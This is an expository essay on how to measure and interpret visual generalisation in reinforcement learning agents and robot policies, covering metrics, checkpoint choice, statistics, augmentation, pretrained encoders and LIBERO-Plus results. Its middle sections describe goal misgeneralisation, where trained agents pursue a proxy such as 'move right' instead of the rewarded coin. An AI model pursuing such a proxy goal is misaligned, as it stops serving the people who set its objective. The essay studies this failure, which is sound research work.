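The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so nobody can know the right first move. The test is still fair, because an agent can explore and the human players who set the baseline had to explore too. For other tests, fairness depends on what a policy can find out while it can still succeed.

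Suppose an agent steers a car left or right at each of ten bends and earns 1 point for each correct turn. The controls work normally in training, but in half of the test episodes the experimenter swaps left and right without changing the picture. Any policy without memory averages 5 points across the test episodes. A policy with memory can use the result of the first turn to correct its steering, so it can average 9.5 points, half a point for the first bend and 9 for the others. The best possible average therefore falls from 10 to 9.5, and only losses beyond that half point count against a policy with memory.

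Exploration doesn't always help. If the experimenter secretly changes which turns earn points, and the agent never sees its score during the test, no policy can find out what to do. Exploration is unnecessary when the grass is recoloured or the cars are parked, because a single image contains everything the agent needs to know.

A test can also demand something that training gave the agent no reason to learn. If the controls work normally in every training episode, the agent gains no reward by checking them. Similarly, if a visual shortcut earns full reward in training, the agent has no reason to learn a rule that would still work after a visual shift. One can still ask for a policy that passes such a test, but something other than the training reward must favour the right rule, such as more varied training or the design of the network.

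The best possible score is usually unknown, but a human baseline gives a lower bound on it. If people average 36 points in Freeway with parked cars, the best possible score is at least 36. DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 in this version, a gap of 27 points, but 0 is at least 36 points below the best possible score. The human score also shows that the screen contains enough information for a player with general experience. People already know what cars and roads are, though, so their score doesn't show that an agent could have learned the same thing from Freeway alone.

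Low human scores are harder to interpret. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, people lost 37% of their score above random play, while PPO lost 98%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired or have learned routes that did not fit the new maze. A 37% loss from similar effects would still explain less than half of PPO's loss.

The human baseline also depends on who plays and for how long. In the original Ms. Pac-Man, participants in the HackAtari study averaged 997 points, while the professional testers whose scores researchers often use as a reference averaged 6,952. *VISTA* takes its human baseline for another benchmark, GameWorld, from a single novice. In the HackAtari study, people spent 15 minutes with each variation and could learn from their mistakes, while the frozen agents could not. A strictly zero-shot comparison would count only each person's first attempt.

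## How should a generalisation score be measured and read?

The choice of human baseline can change the result of a generalisation test, and so can decisions about what to count, when during training to test, which test conditions to pool and how to average over training runs. Depending on these choices, experimenters can draw opposite conclusions from the same episodes.

### Distance, success and a policy that doesn't look

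KAGE-Bench reports four measures: return, distance travelled, progress (distance as a share of the 490 units needed for success) and success rate. The same change can affect them very differently. On average, filters over the whole image reduced distance by about 12% but cut the success rate from 0.83 to 0.11. With a filter that randomly shifts the colours, the agent's average progress was 3.6% higher than in training, while its success rate was 91% lower.

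The success threshold explains much of the disagreement. An ideal run covers about 500 units in 500 steps, and an agent that loses more than about ten steps fails. The success rate shows whether the agent can still make a nearly flawless run, while the distance shows whether it can still run and jump at all. Return also includes the game's penalties, so an agent that jumps needlessly gets a lower return than one that covers the same distance without needless jumps.

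A success rate should also be compared with that of a trivial baseline. In KAGE-Bench, a policy that always jumps to the right, without using the image, succeeds in 59% of episodes. Judged by success rate, changing the look of the agent's character was the mildest kind of change, lowering the trained agents' rate only from 76% to 60%. But that is almost exactly the blind policy's rate, so success rate alone would suggest that the agents had lost all the benefit of using the image. Their return, however, fell only from about −293 to −409, and remained far above the blind policy's return of about −5,000. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore interpret success and return together.

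### A smaller gap can belong to the worse policy

Cherepanov and colleagues found that some gaps between training and test scores in their results were small only because the agent failed in training as well. The gap can also mislead when both policies are competent. Their agent trained on three photographs did no worse in the test than in training, while the agent trained on a single photograph lost 9 percentage points. The single-photograph agent still did better on the new background, with 85% against 78%. With ten runs each, a couple of unlucky runs could account for the difference, so this is weak evidence about how many photographs to train on. It does show that the test score is needed to judge how well a policy copes with a change, because the gap measures only how much the change affects it.

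HackAtari contains a similar case on a larger scale. IMPALA lost more than half its score in most of the games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues report that its average over all the variations they tested was still above expert human level, because it had started so far above it.

In an invented example, two policies play a level 500 units long. Each policy earns 1 point per unit and must cover at least 490 units to succeed. In ten training episodes, policy A always covers 500 units, while policy B covers 500 in six episodes and 200 in four. In ten test episodes, A always covers 440 units, while B covers 500 in five episodes and 200 in five.

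| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test return | 440 | 350 | A |
| Test success rate | 0% | 50% | B |
| Gap in return | 60 | 30 | B |
| Worst test episode | 440 | 200 | A |

B is the better choice if only finished levels count. If the aim is to measure how much skill survived the change, A has kept more, and the fact that it repeatedly stops at 440 suggests that there is a single obstacle it no longer recognises. If a blind policy also succeeds in half the episodes, B's 50% is no evidence that it uses the picture.

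### Which moment of training counts?

A policy's performance in new conditions can rise and fall during training, so its score depends on which saved version, or checkpoint, the experimenters test. Cherepanov and colleagues tested each KAGE-Bench run every 300 updates, in both the training and the test conditions, with 128 episodes each time. For each run they kept the highest value of each measure, then averaged these values over ten runs. They call the result an upper envelope because it shows the best a method achieved at any point.

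The best training score and the best test score can come from different checkpoints, so the published gap between them may not describe any single network. Taking the maximum also favours lucky measurements. Suppose the true success rate is 10% at each of 20 checkpoints. With 128 episodes per checkpoint, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 estimates is about 15% on average.

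Picking the checkpoint with the best test score makes a reported failure more convincing. If an agent's best result on a noisy background was 1%, no tested checkpoint could cope with the noise. A reported success is less convincing, because whoever deploys an agent has to pick a checkpoint before knowing how it will score in the new conditions. Picking by test score uses information from the test to choose the policy, even though no weights change. Experimenters can avoid this by using the last checkpoint, or by choosing on the training conditions or on a third set of conditions not used for the final test.

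The choice of checkpoint can reverse published rankings. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives agents only 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 games. The original results for the algorithm CURL used a protocol based on maximum scores, while those for an older algorithm, DER, used scores from the end of training, and CURL appeared better. When Agarwal's team applied CURL's protocol to DER, DER's scores rose far above those reported for CURL.

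### Pooled tests and missing failures

Pooling familiar and new conditions in one test set raises the score, as in KAGE-Bench's growing mixtures of background colours. If a share w of the episodes uses the old background, the success rate on the new ones is

s_new = (s_mixed − w · s_old) / (1 − w)

If an agent succeeds in 95% of episodes on black and 52% on an equal mixture of black and white, it succeeds in only 9% on white.

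Averaging a score over different kinds of change can also blur the differences between them. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) separate nuisance changes, after which the old behaviour still works, from counterfactual changes, which require a different action. For a robot arm, rewording an instruction is a nuisance change, and swapping two objects' positions is a counterfactual one. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, on four suites of simulated tasks. Within every suite, both models did better on each kind of nuisance change than on each kind of counterfactual change. On the counterfactual changes, success was at least 42 percentage points lower than on the original tasks.

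### How many runs are enough?

The standard deviations in AttentionAgent's scores don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single random seed "an anecdote".

Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to find out how much published results depend on luck. Most earlier results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. The usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable.

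They recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. To show the uncertainty, they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as the experiment had, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of this new set.
3. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

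The bootstrap works well with about ten runs per task, but with three its intervals are too narrow. Blüml and colleagues used it on HackAtari with three trained agents per game, so their intervals probably understate the uncertainty, though wider intervals would hardly change a finding that scores fell from thousands of points to zero. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap as a default, but advises researchers to look at the distribution of their scores first, since other methods can give tighter intervals when their assumptions hold.

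Many reported improvements look less certain when analysed this way. Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed six methods on Procgen, with ten runs per game, and estimated how likely each was to beat an earlier one on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% probability of beating PLR. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities between 50% and 70%.

The interquartile mean can hide failures in generalisation tests. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of episodes on six new backgrounds and in none on two others. The mean is 67.5%, but the interquartile mean is 90%, because it discards the two failures along with two of the successes. Anyone worried about drastic visual changes would want to know about those failures. Agarwal's team also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, which would show that a quarter of the results are zero.

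Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. With 34 independent comparisons and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 83%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.15% for each.

### The coin that the agent runs past

Even a precise score can't show whether an agent has lost its skill or is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the first capability generalisation failure and the second goal misgeneralisation. Their main experiment uses CoinRun, where the coin normally lies at the far right of the level.

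Researchers trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents learned to reach it reliably. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles on their way to the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin.

A second test helped to identify what the agents pursued. During training the coin had always been next to the end wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. The researchers made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent kept going through it. This suggests a rule like "move right".

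Across 950 images, the critic, which is the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave much higher estimates near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The same trained agent therefore had a policy that favoured going right and a critic that assigned high value to the wall, although the only reward had come from the coin.

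Nothing in the agents' training distinguished these rules. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin far less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

An agent can still collect a displaced coin by accident, so its collection rate alone can make it look partly successful. Langosco's team calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agents missed it only slightly less often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a policy that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and right.

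With so many levels, the 3.6-point difference is far too large to be chance variation between them. But it is not evidence that the agent was looking for the coin, because avoiding monsters and lava also helps an agent survive long enough to bump into the coin. In one episode, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

### Recording what the agent does instead

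Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent was pursuing some reward, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its test reward is low and the goal explanation makes the path more probable than the fixed rule does. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, the calculated probability of goal pursuit was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that moved at random until they reached a memorised route. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

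A simpler check is to score the same episodes against the suspected wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, agents trained in the ordinary way collected little of the intended reward but scored highly on reaching the corner, which shows that they could still navigate.

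This failure persisted until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner. In a variant where the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough. Rare exceptions have little effect on training because a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 1% of the achievable reward if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes. When the researchers instead trained more often on mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return, 1% was enough for the corner maze too.

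Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested goals more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with different objects. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

Each agent's choices mostly fit a single ranking of the objects. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training through the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco's team found the reverse with other objects. Their agent was trained to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between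 a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The feature an agent follows evidently depends on the objects, and the training reward doesn't determine it.

Large robot policies show a similar pattern. In the altered table-top tasks of *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy still made the motions of grasping a bottle of salad dressing after the experimenters had removed it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the robot's gripper first closed. Five of six models closed it almost exclusively where the requested object had been. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. In 13 of those 42 episodes, the object lay where another training task had taught the arm to reach, which leaves 29.

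The attention in π0.5 followed the object even when the arm did not. The tokens for the object's name gave the moved object 6.4 times as much attention as an average part of the image. To find out why the arm still went to the old place, the researchers blocked connections inside the network. Reaches to the moved object fell from 29 to 0 when the image tokens could not attend to the instruction, but rose from 29 to 64 when the action tokens could not attend to it directly. The network was using the object's new location, but the direct connection also steered the arm towards the place learned in training. Cutting that connection made almost no difference in the original scenes, where 199 of 200 reaches succeeded, because both influences led to the same place.

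Chen and colleagues had people label what π0.5 did in 381 test episodes. In 69% it followed a behaviour from training, in 27% it did or nearly did what the changed task required, and in 4% its movements became incoherent. In nine episodes they both swapped two objects and shifted them by 10 centimetres. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but went to the wrong object. A success rate would not distinguish these nine failures from episodes in which the arm moved incoherently. These policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, so the word "goal" applies less strictly to them than to the CoinRun agent.

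### The cat and the fake lane

AttentionAgent failed in both ways. The car that crossed to the fake lane could still drive well but followed the wrong road. If the fake lane also earned points and the car scored about as well there as it had on the real one, that would confirm that it had kept its driving skill.

The car that stopped in front of the cat video showed no such skill. We would expect it to stand still if its controller could no longer use its input. The selected patches lay on the cat, which could mean that the car had "found" it. Moving the cat to the other side of the screen would test this, because a car pursuing the cat should turn towards it.

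The official score can't distinguish the two failures. If each car covers 5% of the real track in 1,000 steps, both score −50, but they need different fixes. The car on the fake lane needs training in which some roads earn no reward, and the car with the cat needs an attention module that keeps selecting the road.

### What a report should state

A report of a generalisation test should give readers enough detail to tell such cases apart. The table lists what the report should contain, using KAGE-Bench's change from a black background to noise as an example.

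| What to state | In this test |
|---|---|
| What changed and what stayed fixed | Only the background changed |
| What the agent saw in training | A black background, for 25 million steps |
| Scores in both conditions, on several measures | Success 0.90 and 0.01, return −112 and −1,979, distance 73% lower in the test |
| Score of a policy that ignores the image | Success 0.59, return about −5,000 |
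| Evidence that a policy could pass by using the image | None of the 34 pairs trains an agent on noise |
| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Highest value during training, separately for each measure |
| Number of runs and episodes, with uncertainty | Ten runs, 128 episodes per checkpoint, standard errors |
| Separate scores for each test condition | Noise is the only test background |
| What the agent did when it failed | The measures show only that it covered less ground |

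Agarwal and colleagues also urge researchers to publish the score of every run, so that others can recalculate the results with a different measure.

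## Do wider training data and pretrained vision solve the problem?

If every training episode has the same background, a policy can earn full reward with a rule that fails on a different background. Two possible remedies are to train on more varied images and to start from a vision model pretrained on other data. More varied images have helped in part. With NetRand's random filters, AttentionAgent could drive on two of the four backgrounds where it had failed, and KAGE-Bench agents trained on photographs lost little performance on a new photograph.

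### Two pictures with one target

Altering the training images tends to make a policy more robust but harder to train. DrQ, the baseline in several earlier comparisons, learns a function Q(o, a) that estimates the discounted reward to come if the agent sees image o and takes action a. In its simplest form, this kind of learning moves the estimate towards a target:

q = r + γ max Q′(o′, a′), over all actions a′

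Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next image and Q′ is a slowly updated copy of Q. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) traces the difficulty to two causes. If the next image is altered as well, the target varies randomly, and if the network learns only from altered images, its estimates can become poor for ordinary images too.

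Their method, SVEA, computes the target from the unaltered next image, then fits the estimates for both versions of the current image to it:

loss = ½ (Q(o, a) − q)² + ½ (Q(o_altered, a) − q)²

There is no separate term that rewards consistency, but a little algebra reveals one. The loss equals

(average of the two estimates − q)² + (half the difference between them)²

With a target of 10 and estimates of 9 and 4, the first formula gives 0.5 + 18 = 18.5, and the second gives 12.25 + 6.25, which is also 18.5. The network can therefore reduce its loss by making the two estimates agree. The part that chooses actions trains only on unaltered images, but it becomes more robust because it shares its image-processing layers with Q.

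On the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, the benefit depended on how the training images were altered. These are returns for the walking task, out of a maximum of 1,000:

| Test | DrQ | SVEA with random filters | SVEA with blended photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colour changes | 520 | 760 | 749 |
| Video in place of the sky | 682 | 612 | 819 |
| Video in place of the whole background | 104 | Not given | 377 |

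The filters, the same kind NetRand uses, helped with new colours but not with video. Photographs helped with both, but the agent that used them still did badly when video replaced the floor as well.

Hansen and colleagues also swapped the convolutional encoder for a vision transformer, which applies self-attention to patches of the image. The walking task with strong colour changes gave these results:

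| Training method | Encoder | Return in training | Return in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | Convolutional | 892 | 520 |
| DrQ with random filters | Convolutional | 560 | 569 |
| SVEA with random filters | Convolutional | 833 | 760 |
| DrQ | Transformer | 920 | 94 |
| DrQ with random filters | Transformer | 286 | 470 |
| SVEA with random filters | Transformer | 918 | 877 |

The attention-based encoder had both the worst and the best test score, depending on how it was trained. This is one task with five training runs per method, and the transformer uses soft attention, so the result doesn't carry over directly to AttentionAgent. But it shows that an attention-based network can depend on varied training images even more than a convolutional one does. The second row is another case where a smaller gap doesn't mean better generalisation, because adding filters to DrQ mostly lowered its training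 return.

SVEA is less effective when several things change at once. In a task where a simulated robot arm pushes a cube to a mark, its convolutional version succeeded in 72% of training episodes but only 48% of test episodes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. DrQ fell from 76% to 26%. In KAGE-Bench, it failed to learn the game at all.

### Hiding the background

Instead of teaching a policy to tolerate backgrounds, a designer can remove them, using the kind of object detector that protected River Raid agents from new colours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* calls this method OCCAM and compares several kinds of mask. "Object masks" keep the pixels inside a box around each object, while "binary masks" paint each box white, which also hides the objects' colours. PPO agents trained on 40 million frames of the original games scored as follows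 on the originals and on altered versions:

| Game and change | Whole picture | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: boxers recoloured | 96 to −2 | 97 to 77 | 99 to 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball recoloured | 290 to 52 | 324 to 171 | 360 to 349 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 21 to −4 | 21 to 20 | 21 to 11 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 32 to 7 | 33 to 0 | 33 to 0 |
| River Raid: river runs straight | 7,849 to 6,689 | 7,939 to 2,904 | 8,077 to 2,705 |

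The masks made the agents robust to new colours and, to a surprising degree, to the Pong shortcut. The paper suggests that masking and the convolutional network's focus on nearby pixels together led the agents to follow the ball, which is what hits the paddle. The binary-mask result for Pong is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −2 to 20.

Masking can make agents generalise worse, as it did in River Raid. The masks hide the riverbanks because they aren't objects, and the masked agents apparently memorised the river's course. When the river changed shape, they lost almost two thirds of their score, while the agent that could see the banks lost 15%. By Irpan and Song's standard, the test is partly unfair to the masked agents because their input no longer contains the information they need, but the designer's choice of mask caused that. Similarly, in CarRacing, a detector of moving objects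 would keep the car and hide the road.

The detector in these experiments was built for Atari games and also worked on the altered versions. In a cluttered kitchen, an unfamiliar background could cause a detector itself to fail.

### Letting attention decide what to vary

Seeker, a method for robot arms, learns which parts of a picture to keep. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention from Action, for Action*, train it by imitation. It sees recordings of successful demonstrations and learns to predict the demonstrator's next movement, with no labels for where to look. It works in three steps:

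1. A frozen pretrained encoder, DINOv3, turns the camera image into 196 patches of features.
2. A query that starts from the task and the state of the gripper reads the patches, takes in what it finds and reads again, three times in all.
3. The smallest set of patches that holds more than 80% of the attention becomes the region of interest.

Like AttentionAgent, Seeker makes a hard selection of image patches. But Seeker can vary the number of patches, its query depends on what the robot is doing, and its policy receives the selected part of the image rather than just coordinates.

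Seeker's attention also controls how the policy's training pictures vary. Each training image I is blended with a random texture:

I_new = M · I + (1 − M) · texture

The mask M ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 depending on how much attention each place gets, so the most important places keep 80% of their original appearance and the least important keep 30%. The policy therefore receives images of the same gripper and objects against many surroundings, without heavy changes to the details it needs.

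On a real arm with three tasks and 20 attempts per task and condition, these were the average success rates:

| Method | Familiar conditions | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored training images, no cropping | 35% | 13% | 10% |
| Cropping around a predicted gripper position | 48% | 20% | 20% |
| Seeker | 77% | 72% | 48% |

Seeker did best everywhere and was barely affected by new lighting, but a new background still reduced its successes by more than a third. When the task was carrying coffee beans on a spoon, success fell from 85% to 35%. The Seeker policies used both cropping and guided blending, so the real-robot test doesn't show how much each contributed.

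### Pretrained encoders, if training leaves them alone

A policy trained from scratch learns only the visual features that help it earn reward, whereas an encoder pretrained on millions of varied photographs has already been trained on many textures and lighting conditions. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this pretraining helps DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and trains its policy on those predictions. They replaced its convolutional encoder with one of two pretrained transformers, DINOv2 or CLIP. They kept the new encoder frozen, fine-tuned the last quarter of its layers, or fine-tuned all of them.

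In one task, a simulated arm picked up household objects from a table. Unseen objects in new positions lowered returns by only 4.7% on average across all the models. When the table was also changed from light to dark wood, the agent trained from scratch lost 106% of its return above the random-play baseline, so it did slightly worse than random. It tended to turn its camera away from the table. The agent with a partly adjusted DINOv2 encoder lost 28%.

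In a driving task where agents trained in clear weather, an agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its return in mildly bad weather and 87% in severe weather. An agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%.

Adjusting the whole encoder removed much of the benefit. Fully adjusted encoders failed on the dark table, as the one trained from scratch did, and their performance also collapsed in severe weather. They had lost most of their ability to classify ordinary photographs, which suggests that training on one scene had overwritten what they had learned in pretraining. In an example with CLIP, the frozen and partly adjusted encoders kept their attention on the object to pick up when the table changed, while the fully adjusted one spread its attention over the table.

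These results come from three training runs per model, and pretrained encoders didn't help in every test. When the objects and positions were new but the table was familiar, the agent trained from scratch still did better, as an earlier study had also found. Pretraining doesn't make an encoder robust to changes in viewpoint either, since PIE-G performed much worse with a new camera view in RL-ViGen.

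### Robots trained by imitation

Vision-language-action models combine wide training data and pretrained vision on the largest scale. OpenVLA, an early open model, joins two pretrained image encoders to a language model with 7 billion parameters, and it was trained on more than 970,000 recorded robot movements. Like most such models, it learns by imitation rather than from reward. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language pretraining combined with imitation as the dominant approach to robotic manipulation.

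Imitation has a simple objective. If the demonstrator took action a* after seeing image o with a given instruction, training reduces

loss = −log π(a* | o, instruction)

OpenVLA divides each dimension of a movement into 256 intervals and predicts the right one the way a language model predicts the next word. It can still learn shortcuts, but they now predict the demonstrator's movement instead of the reward. If the soup tin is in the same place in every demonstration, "reach for that spot" and "reach for the soup" fit the data equally well.

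### LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up, moves and arranges household objects. By 2025 several models succeeded in more than 95% of episodes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered 40 of the LIBERO tasks in seven ways. They generated 14,000 variants, removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030.

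A year later, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested a version of the model ABot-M0 on all of them. A second model comes from *ΔWAM* (2026). It is a world action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. In the table, the first two columns of success rates are from Fei and colleagues:

| Change | What it involves | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
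|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original tasks | 76.5% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 8.1% | 88.7% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor or table | 34.8% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog, distortion | 15.2% | 75.8% | 90.2% | 96.4% |
| Instructions | Longer or less direct wording | 23.0% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 91.2% |
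| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 28.5% | 74.2% | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| Camera | Scene camera moved or turned | 0.8% | 56.4% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | Joints begin at other angles | 3.5% | 31.9% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| All changes | | 15.6% | 69.6% | 80.0% | About 82.8% |

The last figure is a recalculation. The paper reports a success rate of 87.8% over all variants, but averaging its results for the seven categories, weighted by the number of variants in each, gives about 82.8%.

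The table suggests that policies now mostly still work when the background is replaced, but not when the geometry changes. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern after redesigning only the part of a model that outputs movements, with 93.3% for backgrounds, 69.7% for cameras and 66.0% for starting poses. Both conclusions need qualifying.

### How new are the backgrounds?

OpenVLA-OFT had already reached 93.3% in October 2025, so the rise from 34.8% to 94.1% doesn't reflect a year of progress. This fine-tuned relative of OpenVLA outputs several continuous movements at a time instead of predicting them step by step. It can also use a second camera, on the robot's wrist, but a version without it scored 93.6%, so the extra camera doesn't explain the model's success with backgrounds.

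That version started from OpenVLA's pretrained weights, yet the two models differ by almost 59 percentage points on new backgrounds, so large-scale pretraining alone did not produce the robustness. The gap came mainly from the later training or the way the model outputs movements. OpenVLA was also weaker on the original tasks, which explains some of the gap but can't explain most of it.

The background changes in LIBERO-Plus are moderate. Fei and colleagues replaced the texture of the room, table or floor with one from a collection of 950, for example swapping painted walls for brick. This can alter a large part of the image, but the background stays still, and the furniture and objects keep their shapes. Extra objects belong to the layout category. The test is closer to the dark wooden table of Jones and colleagues than to the flickering noise on which AttentionAgent failed, so 94% on LIBERO-Plus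 is not evidence that these models could cope with video or noise behind the scene.

However, easy cases alone don't explain the high score. Filtering and balancing left 1,076 of the 2,000 generated background variants, compared with 1,599 for cameras, which suggests that the filter removed more easy backgrounds than easy camera views.

Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, so it wasn't trained on the altered scenes either. ΔWAM was fine-tuned on "the official demonstrations", but its paper doesn't specify whether these include the altered scenes that Fei and colleagues released for training. ΔWAM's low camera score suggests that they don't, since training on those scenes raised another model's score.

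### Is geometry the limit?

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings with new backgrounds, lighting, noise, instructions, distracting objects and camera positions, but no new starting poses:

| Change in the test | Before | After | Did the extra data include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
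| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |

Camera changes went from one of the hardest categories to one of the easiest, while starting poses stayed hard. A low camera score may therefore reflect training from one viewpoint rather than an inability to handle new ones. However, the test was lenient because the training cameras differed from the test cameras by about 5° around the scene, so most test views were close to views seen in training. Suh and colleagues saw something similar when a camera went black. Training with the fault restored most of the lost performance, while adjusting the attention shares hardly helped.

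"Geometry" also covers changes that have little in common. Moving the camera is a visual shift, whereas a new starting pose changes the starting state, so the arm has to follow a different path. ΔWAM scores 96.2% with new starting poses and 60.9% with moved cameras, while X-VLA, another model in its comparison, scores 89.7% and 23.4%. A general difficulty with geometry can't explain these gaps.

New camera views are a more consistent weakness than object layout. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark with two-armed robots, *ΔWAM* reports 91.2% for new backgrounds but 19.1% for new camera views, where the best model reached only 45.6%. For object layout, ΔWAM scored 58.4% on LIBERO-Plus and 91.3% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus.

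The ordering also depends on how large the changes are. In LIBERO-Plus, the camera can move 15° to 75° around the scene or to twice its normal distance, and nobody knows which wall texture would be an equally strong change. Ma and colleagues give the same caution about their comparison of the categories.

In the camera variants, only the scene camera moves, while the wrist camera stays fixed to the arm. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.4% of these variants with its wrist camera and 10.4% without it. A robot with two cameras may therefore pass by relying on the wrist camera.

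### A steady arm that isn't listening

A policy can also be insensitive to the background because it repeats a learned movement, like the simulated robots that ran without using the image. The robot-arm models do use vision, since their success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out all cameras, but they seem to use it for less than the task requires.

Adding distracting objects barely affected several of the models, but moving the target object lowered their success sharply, evidently because they relied on it being near its usual place. Removing the instruction hardly changed OpenVLA-OFT's success on tasks that involve picking up a named object. When the instruction asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and in nearly all the episodes examined the arm carried out the original task. In one, it picked up the alphabet soup after being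 told to pick up the butter.

In a similar case from LIBERO-PRO, a policy went through the motions of grasping a bottle that was no longer there. Together, these tests make a high score on changed backgrounds weaker evidence of generalisation. A policy that has learned roughly where to reach, and uses vision only to adjust its grip, would score well with new wall textures but badly with displaced objects.

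### Does practice with rewards help?

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning exposes a model to the results of its own mistakes. RIPT-VLA adds a stage of reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT. The model makes several attempts from the same starting situation and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attempt is scored by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from its own. If two of four attempts succeed, each success scores 1 − ⅓ = ⅔ and each failure 0 − ⅔ = −⅔, so training makes the model more likely to repeat the successful movements.

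On the original tasks, Fei and colleagues measured 97.5% for RIPT-VLA and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Plus, reinforcement learning brought no improvement at all:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 93.3% | 91.6% |
| Camera | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9% | 31.2% |
| All changes | 69.6% | 68.4% |

This would make sense if the practice took place in familiar scenes. RIPT-VLA discards any situation in which all attempts have the same result, because they give it nothing to compare. A model that succeeds 97.1% of the time in every situation would succeed in all eight attempts about 79% of the time, so RIPT-VLA would discard most of its practice. Familiar scenes also don't penalise shortcuts. Practice in varied scenes might give a different result, but this comparison covers only one model and doesn't test that.

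### From simulated walls to real tables

A robot in a new room would face a new background, lighting and arrangement of objects, and probably a different camera position, all at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials for each pair. As in the Distracting Control Suite, performance was consistently worse than it would have been if the changes had independent effects, so high scores for each change separately overstate how well a model would do in a new room.

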